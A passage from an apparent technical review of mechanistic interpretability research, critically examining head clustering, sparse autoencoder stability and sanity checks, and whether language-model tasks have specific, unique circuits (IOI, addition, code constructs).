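Xu counts all four dense results as passes, including a weak pass for the diffuse 25-head group in Pythia. The artificial prompts, which contain repeated sequences for the model to continue, are poor evidence for or against a circuit because OLMo almost always fails on them. It got 20 of 2,000 (1%) right with the group intact and five with it removed.

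On natural text, OLMo's accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%, but it is harder to say how much of that drop is due to the clustering. For the artificial prompts, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group. For natural text, the random heads could come from any layer, while the groups were in the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia. Every later layer builds on those early outputs, so ten early heads might do more damage than ten heads picked at random from the whole model, even if the clustering had found nothing. The tests with matched layers gave z-scores of about 2, and the much larger z-scores came from the tests without matching. Xu also points out that the z-score of 36 partly reflects how little the five random results varied. With only five controls, a rank test cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

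Xu recommends the logit of the correct token as the main measure. In Pythia, on natural text, removing the group lowered this logit from 12.19 to 9.19 (z = −52.5) but raised loss by only 0.05. Xu takes the gap as a sign that later layers partly rebuild what the group contributed. A simpler explanation is that the other logits fell too, since subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A 0.05 rise in loss means the correct token became only about 5% less probable, so the competing logits must have fallen by nearly as much. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the group matters, but far less than one would infer from the z-score. The logit difference used for IOI avoids this problem because a shift common to both names cancels out.

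Clustering the mixture-of-experts model's heads on all the natural text did not recover the known head types. Agreement with those types was 0.006 on the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, compared with 0.199 in OLMo and 0.350 in Pythia. Xu suspected that different routes through the experts were obscuring the head types, so he sorted the prompts into four sets by route and clustered the heads again within each set. In one set of 637 prompts, agreement rose to 0.191. When the prompts were instead divided into four sets at random, agreement averaged 0.085 over ten divisions and never exceeded 0.151.

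The pattern passed a sensible chance control but failed the ablation test. Removing the 22 heads lowered the loss on those 637 prompts, and lowered it by more, 1.25, on the other 1,363. Accuracy on the 637 prompts fell by 1.7 percentage points, about as much as when random heads were removed. The correct token's logit also fell on these prompts, by 1.52. Xu describes this as the wrong direction, but by the study's own criteria a fall counts as damage. That logit is unreliable by itself, so loss and accuracy are better evidence, and neither shows that the model depends on these heads.

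This is only one group in one model, and its heads are spread over eight layers, with only two of a recognised type. Removing random heads also lowered the average loss on natural text in all three models, which is odd for trained networks and makes loss on these prompts a doubtful measure of damage.

Attention patterns were also an unreliable guide to which heads mattered for performance. After 1,000 training steps, the heads in OLMo that would later attend to the first token hardly did so, but removing them already hurt accuracy (z = −6.1). In Pythia at step 512, previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them did no harm.

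### Triangles made of overlapping features

Null clusters are most useful when a procedure looks for a particular shape. A model that tracks three possibilities could represent their probabilities as a point in a triangle, with each corner meaning certainty about one possibility and the middle meaning complete uncertainty. Small transformers trained on sequences from known random processes develop such shapes. Levinson (*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) looked for them in Gemma-2-9B, which has about 9 billion parameters.

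Levinson clustered the 16,384 dictionary vectors of a sparse autoencoder so that the vectors in each group lay close to a common low-dimensional subspace, then fitted triangles and tetrahedra to the activity of each group. Screening identified thirteen promising groups. When Levinson assigned the vectors to groups at random, keeping the same distribution of group sizes, three groups passed the same screening.

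Random groups can pass because activations can easily form a triangle without representing probabilities. Suppose three features respond to first-, second- and third-person text respectively. The activations then have three extremes, and a triangle fits them. Where two features are active at once, the points fall between the corners and look like probability split between two options. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact.

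To detect it, Levinson predicted the log-probabilities of 50 next tokens from the position in the triangle and, separately, from the best single feature in the group. The reasoning is that if the position predicts better, it contains information about the mixture that no single feature has. Five of the 13 candidates passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of those passed in both places. None of the three null clusters passed.

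That contrast is weaker than it looks. If candidates and null clusters were equally likely to pass, all five passes would still fall among the 13 candidates 29% of the time:

C(13, 5) / C(16, 5) = 1,287 / 4,368 = 0.29

The comparison also favours the triangle because a position in it consists of several numbers, while the single-feature prediction uses only one. Suppose a token's log-probability is −2 in first-person text, −4 in second-person text and −6 in third-person text, all equally common, and each kind of text activates only its own feature. The best single feature explains 75% of the variation because it doesn't distinguish between the other two kinds. The position in the triangle identifies all three kinds and so explains 100%, even though no text in this example is a mixture of kinds. A fairer comparison would predict from all the group's features together.

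Levinson also steered the model toward particular corners and had another language model judge whether the new text matched the corner's description. The eight candidates with usable descriptions scored from 0.118 to 0.419, and the null clusters from 0.150 to 0.358. Only one candidate, a group of six features related to grammatical person, had a predictive advantage and also scored higher on steering than every null cluster. But the judge could hardly recognise one of its three corners in ordinary text. Levinson treats the results as preliminary and says they do not confirm that the model tracks probabilities.

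### Different seeds, different features

A code that appears in only one training run may depend more on that run than on the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Because the order of features is arbitrary, they matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

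By this standard, two autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in no other run. Some of these unshared features had excellent descriptions. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language and scored 0.91 on the detection test, while the most similar feature in another run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder offers a useful way to divide up the activations, but not the only possible one.

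Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that the right design can achieve consistency. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. They also apply an existing theorem that exact sparse solutions are unique, up to the order and scale of the features, if the dictionary is well behaved and the data are rich enough. The 0.80 average doesn't directly contradict the 30%, which is the share of features with similarity above 0.7. The two groups also disagree about which design is stable, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders more dependent on the seed than the older kind with a sparsity penalty.

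In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and examined which features failed to reappear across runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser rule that compared only decoder vectors and let several features share a match. Most features came back nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to capitals, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to offset how rarely they were active.

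The unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Two runs can find the same plane but different axes within it. This overlap is reassuring if the goal is to learn what information is present, but it doesn't make an argmax code stable, because the code depends on the axes.

The amount of training data also affects how many features recur between runs. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 5 million tokens reproduced only 2.2% of the reference features by the strict rule, and 50 million reproduced 28.9%. Reconstruction was close to the reference with much less data. O'Neill and Bui trained on ten prompts, so any particular code they found is unlikely to have a counterpart in another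 run. Their method requires only that the ranking of heads be repeatable, which is a weaker requirement, and the AUC varied little between runs.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Repeatable features could still reflect the text more than anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested this by comparing trained Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with versions whose weights had been randomised in several ways. In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and randomised networks scored about equally well. In the smallest, descriptions of the trained network's features scored clearly higher. Scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that features could no longer track particular words.

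*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* did find one measure that separated the networks, which was how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the randomised ones, features mostly stayed tied to one token or a few. The study concludes only that a high average score does not prove that autoencoders have learned something from trained models. Earlier work on one-layer transformers and on chess-playing models had found clear differences between trained and random networks.

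Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed its encoder or decoder vectors at random values, or required the decoder vectors to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. On activations from models such as Gemma-2-2B, these constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. However, the mildest restriction still allows considerable learning, since a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in a learned direction.

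In a synthetic test with 3,200 known features that varied widely in frequency, three of the four designs explained 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and nearly all of the features when they were equally common. This gives Song and colleagues some support on the choice of design, although real features are not equally common.

### Supervised features as a yardstick

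A test on a task with a known circuit can be stricter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a dictionary for IOI by hand and used it to judge autoencoders. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name to predict (IO), the repeated name (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos). The feature for "IO is Mary" at a given head is that head's average activation on prompts where Mary is the answer, minus its average on all prompts. The reconstruction adds three such features to the overall average ā:

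â = ā + u_IO + u_S + u_Pos

To measure sufficiency, they replaced the activations a of a whole class of heads with â and divided the resulting logit difference by the normal one, about 3.3. To measure necessity, they kept only what the reconstruction misses, ā + (a − â), and compared the result with replacing every activation by ā:

necessity = 1 − |LD(error only) − LD(average)| / |LD(normal) − LD(average)|

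LD is the mean logit difference. If it is 3.3 normally, 0.3 with the average and 0.6 with the error only, necessity is 1 − (0.6 − 0.3)/(3.3 − 0.3) = 0.90, meaning that the leftover error restores only a tenth of the logit difference that averaging removes.

The supervised dictionary and ordinary autoencoders trained on IOI prompts did well on both tests, but autoencoders trained on general web text did not.

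Editing was harder. To change the answer from John to Mary, the researchers subtracted one supervised feature and added another, which is the same operation as moving an activation between cluster means. With an autoencoder, they removed one active feature and added one from a prompt with the desired name. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as when they patched in the real activation from that prompt. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an autoencoder with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could succeed by replacing all of it, much as a codebook with one code per prompt gets perfect purity.

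Ordinary autoencoders were much worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. Two newer designs, gated and especially TopK autoencoders, were competitive with it, particularly when the researchers could choose the best features for each edit regardless of their labels. An autoencoder with frozen random decoder vectors did much worse than a trained one. The broader scores of Korznikov and colleagues showed little of this difference between trained and random decoders, although the two studies used different models and designs, and this one was a causal test on a single well-understood task.

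An earlier version of the same paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), found that autoencoders fell short of supervised features. Adding newer designs to the comparison gave a better result, but that result still depends on already knowing the answer. The competitive autoencoders were trained only on IOI prompts, and the researchers set TopK to three active features because the supervised dictionary has three. The three attributes came from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand, so the same comparison cannot be made for a task that nobody has analysed.

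## Whether a task has a circuit of its own

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit for addition and shows that the model can't add without it. The model may also need the same components for everything else it does, and a second search may find other components that work just as well. To call the result "the addition circuit", the researcher has to show that it is specific to addition and that the model has no other circuit for addition.

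### Heads and blocks that serve every task

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across the examples of a task and specific to that task. It used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, plus Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

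For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit S contains the components that appear in at least half of these single-prompt circuits C_i. Consistency is the average share of a single-prompt circuit that the task's circuit covers:

consistency = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

To measure specificity, they set the outputs of a circuit's components to zero and recorded the fall in accuracy. For task A:

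gap = drop on A without A's circuit − average drop on A without another task's circuit

If a task loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without one of the other five circuits, the gap is 2 points. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons in place of heads and blocks. They also used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP, RelP multiplies the change in an activation by a gradient, but it treats attention weights and other non-linear factors as constants when computing the gradient.

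| Circuit made of | Scoring method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit when the components were heads and blocks. Replacing outputs with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusion. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In the Gemma models, the overlap was at least 0.62 and reached 1.00 for logic and IOI.

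MLP blocks account for much of this. In Gemma 2 2B, every task's EAP-IG circuit contains most of the model's 26 MLP blocks and few or none of its 208 heads. The model can hardly do anything without those blocks, so it makes little difference which task's circuit is removed. The circuits in Llama and Qwen consist mostly of heads but also include more than half of the MLP blocks, and their average gaps are at most 2.7 points.

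RelP's circuits have a different weakness. They matter too little to their own tasks to show much specificity. Removing them lowered accuracy more than removing random components of the same kinds did, but the difference was only 11% of a model's normal accuracy, compared with 56% for EAP-IG.

Li and Subramani also looked for task-specific components within the overlapping circuits. They split each pair of circuits into shared components and components exclusive to one circuit, counting only those that appeared on every prompt. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing a task's exclusive components usually hurt the other tasks at least as much as that task. Removing addition's exclusive components, however, eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

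In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of these heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they have no information to move. Another, head 18 of layer 15, puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the "true" and "false" values in logic problems and 47% on the names in IOI. It seems to attend to whichever tokens the current task is about, which would make it useful for all the tasks without being specific to any.

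In 2024, Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick reported that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit were also in its circuit for a task about coloured objects. They took this as a sign that the two tasks share an algorithm. But Li and Subramani found that tasks as different as addition and science questions also share most of their components, so shared heads are evidence of a shared algorithm only if unrelated tasks don't use them too.

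### Fewer, more specific neurons

The results for neurons were the opposite. Removing a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons did, but most of the neurons in one prompt's circuit did not appear in the circuits for other prompts.

Part of the inconsistency may come from the size of the single-prompt circuits. The top 10% of neurons in Gemma 2 2B is about 24,000 neurons, and even the top 1%, the smallest size Li and Subramani tried, is about 2,400. If a few hundred neurons account for most of the effect, the rest of each circuit is close to noise and would change from prompt to prompt.

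A few hundred neurons can be enough for a simple task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000, gave almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the behaviour. In a second experiment, small groups of neurons represented an intermediate step, such as getting from a city to its state before naming the state's capital, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

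Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoder features, partly because they used an MLP block's outputs instead of the neurons inside it. Circuits made of the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those outputs, probably because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. RelP closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoder features.

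A circuit of 200 neurons could still serve several tasks, so its size is weak evidence that it is specific to one. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC tasks, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56. But this measure is hard to interpret when circuits differ in size. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for ARC Challenge has about 170 neurons and the one for the colour questions has about 6,900. Even if the larger circuit contained every neuron of the smaller, their overlap would be only 170 / 6,900 = 0.02.

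The ablations avoid that problem. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own circuit neurons cut accuracy on the ARC and colour tasks by 55–72%, while removing another task's cut it by 26–31% on average. ARC Challenge has the smallest circuit of the six, so the number of neurons removed can't explain why removing its own circuit lowered its accuracy more than removing any other. Removing the IOI neuron circuit didn't lower IOI accuracy, which is unsurprising because these circuits leave out attention heads, and heads perform most of the known computation in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit.

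In the same model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as circuits made of neurons and roughly a tenth the size. They were also a little more consistent, at 17.3% on average compared with 9.4%. On IOI, removing the 256 features that most prompts shared had no effect on accuracy, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary. Some inconsistency is therefore harmless, because a prompt about Mary and a prompt about Alice need different features for the names even if the model chooses between the names in the same way.

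### Training a network to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network instead of the method of searching for circuits. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few input and output connections.

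They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons and individual channels of the attention heads and residual stream) that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. These sets, or circuits, had about one-sixteenth as many connections in the sparse models as in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Performance fell severely when they removed the circuit and kept the rest of the network.

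The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark, copies its type and predicts the matching mark.

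Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with "]" or "]]". One head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. In a long list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls and the model should mistake a nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full sparse model does make this mistake, and so do ordinary models of similar ability. The ordinary models may therefore use a similar method, although other methods could also fail on long lists.

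These circuits are small enough to check by hand, but their parts can also serve other tasks. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the remaining weights in such models can be explained individually, but that a single weight can contribute to many circuits in different ways.

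Gao and colleagues say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and will probably never match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. As a preliminary remedy, they train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one and learn translations between the two models' activations at every layer.

### Programming constructs in two code models

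If the task determines the circuit, separately trained models should develop similar circuits for the same task. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 elements of Python and 57 of Rust, such as loops and import statements. For each element, Wilam wrote some prompts that used it normally and others in which its keyword appeared elsewhere, such as "for" inside a comment.

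Wilam then recorded the output of every MLP block at the last token and counted a number in that output as active if its size exceeded 0.5. Let A be the set that is active whenever the element does its job, and B the set that is active whenever the keyword appears elsewhere. The concept fraction is:

concept fraction = |A − B| / |A|

If 400 numbers are active for every loop and 360 of them are also active when "for" is just a word, the remaining 40 give a fraction of 40/400 = 0.10.

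The two models ranked the elements similarly, with a correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But for both languages, the fraction peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and around layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek. Wilam concludes that the task determines which concepts get circuits and the model determines where those circuits are.

The two models may agree on rankings partly because both read the same prompts, and the rankings could reflect how much the two kinds of prompt differ as text. Wilam finds that the fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is, which is a property of the language. Running the same prompts through an untrained network would show how much agreement the prompts produce by themselves.

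The difference in layers also depends on the fixed cut-off of 0.5. Activations can be larger in some layers and models than in others, so the same cut-off may be strict in one place and lenient in another. In Qwen's late layers, nearly every number passes it. At a cut-off of 0.1, concept fractions were generally close to zero. Adjusting the cut-off to each layer would make comparisons between locations fairer. Wilam also acknowledges that comparing two models can't show which of their many differences matters.

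These are circuits in a looser sense than the others, because Wilam selected the numbers by when they were active and tested their effects only afterwards. The study's ablations indicate that the numbers have an effect.

### Several mechanisms for one task

Even if a circuit is used for only one task, the model might also do that task in other ways. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues have described arithmetic in language models as a collection of heuristics instead of one procedure. For 47 + 38, one heuristic could narrow the answer to numbers between 80 and 90, and another to numbers ending in 5. Only 85 satisfies both. The model would then use different sets of heuristics for different sums, and a circuit averaged over many sums would combine them.

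In 2025, Gur-Arieh and colleagues described three interacting mechanisms for entity binding, where the model has to recall which object is in which box. Rai and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms, and their own circuits fit that view. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for neighbouring positions shared 60–76% of the edges found in either circuit, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41%. Because the overlap falls steadily with distance, the model probably shifts its reliance between mechanisms gradually along the list.

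*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* shows how the same heads can do the same task with different information. Its method starts from the score that decides how strongly a head at position d attends to position s:

score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s, where Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two positions, and Ω is a matrix built from the head's weights. The second equation splits Ω into pairs of directions, u_k and v_k, each with a strength σ_k. A "signal" is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of these directions. The method removes signals from the calculation, most influential first, until the head no longer attends to s. It then repeats the process for the heads that sent those signals. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

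In GPT-2 small, the IOI prompts split into two clear groups by the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M they formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the sentence. The two GPT-2 small groups differed most clearly at name mover head 9.9, which received very different signals at the final "to" in each group.

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct name, Mary, comes second. On prompts like this, four heads mark that name as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to", so head 9.9 attends to the second name. When the correct name comes first, head 9.9 relies instead on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. The original IOI circuit describes both groups of prompts with the same seven classes of heads and omits this difference.

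A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the groups. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted their strongest examples better than random ones, compared with 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese for the multilingual model mGPT. The model used the same components in every language, but many of the signals were language-specific. Prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit similarity and grammatical similarity was 0.83, but across only six pairs of languages.

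### Two IOI circuits with almost nothing in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* goes further and argues that a task can have many unrelated circuits. The researchers searched GPT-2 small for an IOI circuit that works with every other edge set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing the edges R of the first circuit:

L = L_task + λ_s L_size + λ_c L_complete + λ_o (1/|E|) Σ_(e in R) p_e

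L_task penalises wrong answers, and L_size penalises large circuits. L_complete rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail. E is the set of all edges, p_e is the probability that the search keeps edge e, and the λs are weights.

The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two combined. On eight other benchmark tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5–11%, and each circuit got at least 91% right. The researchers conclude that no single circuit should be called the mechanism for a task.

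The overlap is low, but about twice what chance would produce. Two random circuits of these sizes in a graph of 32,491 edges would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges. The difference from chance is much larger across 20 searches, where all 20 IOI circuits shared 11 edges, or 20 edges without the penalty. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share none, though the researchers emphasise how few edges are shared. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, so they look much like a common core.

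Three of the edges, forming a path from the input through the first MLP block and head 10.7 to the output, were enough for 86.7%. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so in the full model it lowers the logit of the name it attends to, which works against the right answer. In the three-edge circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend to every token equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit of "John" about twice as much and leave "Mary" with the higher logit. If that is how the circuit works, it solves IOI by counting names, and we can learn little from it about how the full model does the task.

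The researchers also argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing one from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. But the edges form a single path, so removing one blocks the whole path. The drop after the second removal must therefore have a cause outside that path.

They did find good circuits without any of the three edges when they searched on one name order at a time. But this makes the task easier, because the right answer is always in the same position and a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

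How similar the circuits are also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. Among the IOI circuits found by Edge Pruning, another search method, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.06 when the circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token. More subsets of a network can choose between two names than can match all of the model's predictions.

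### Shared parts, redundancy or an unstable search

There are three competing explanations for why circuits overlap between tasks and vary within them, and they predict different results.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Tasks share general-purpose parts | Removing the shared parts hurts every task. Tasks differ in smaller units, or in what the shared parts transmit. |
| The model has several independent routes to the answer | Removing one route leaves the task intact. Removing all of them ends it. |
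| The search is unstable | Repeated searches on the same kind of input give different circuits, and the edges that differ are interchangeable. |

The hypothesis that tasks share general-purpose parts explains the cross-task results well. Li and Subramani found both effects it predicts. Removing shared blocks did heavy damage, and neurons were more task-specific than blocks. The hypothesis also fits the finding that a name mover receives different signals for different name orders. Instability can't explain why ablating one task's blocks ruins another task, because that damage is a fact about the model, regardless of how the researcher chose the blocks.

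The two IOI circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* don't behave like independent routes, although GPT-2 small does have some redundancy, such as its backup name movers. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. An independent second circuit should have kept working, since 1,193 of its 1,289 edges were still in place. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or setting over a thousand edges to zero disrupts the second circuit as well. The search also favoured circuits whose removal makes the model fail, so it may have included edges because removing them does damage.

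Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) test instability most directly in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. The model read a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and had to predict D. They drew words three times from each of four frequency bands and from a mixture, then used ACDC to find a circuit for each draw in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

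In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the difference between circuits for different bands came from repeating the search with a fresh set of words. Two circuits from different bands had an average overlap of 0.430, while two from the same band overlapped by only 0.446.

Edges that appeared in only one band also helped the other bands nearly as much. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges that all bands shared, the average gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the band where the edges were found, depending on the model. Only 1–2% of the single-band edges turned up in all three searches, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to all bands. In the four larger models, the edges that most bands shared were enough to reach at least 99% of a circuit's accuracy.

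A method that never detects different mechanisms would have given the same result, so the researchers also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on the cue, the model had to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In these models, the same procedure found circuits that differed in their edges and in what they could do.

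These results don't rule out redundancy. An unstable search can return many good circuits only if the model contains many good circuits, and Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that ACDC chooses almost arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. This redundancy is more limited than having two complete, separate mechanisms, because a common core accounts for most of the task performance and many different sets of edges can supply the rest.

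Changing the scoring method can also change a circuit more than changing the task does. For the same task and model, Li and Subramani's EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A difference between two lists of components is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the circuits also fail on each other's prompts.

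A few of Rai and colleagues' pairs of task variants fail in both directions. Interchangeable edges alone wouldn't produce this, although an unlucky search could still explain the smaller failures.

The test has to keep only the selected connections. Many earlier comparisons selected whole heads and left all of their outgoing connections intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that leaving them intact can raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points, because it includes connections the search had rejected. Two circuits can then appear to work on each other's inputs even when their selected connections alone do not.

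Their own circuits include or exclude each edge for all positions in the text at once, and don't record what the edge transmits. A comparison of edges would therefore miss a difference if the models handled rare and common words with the same edges but different signals, as GPT-2 small does for the two name orders.
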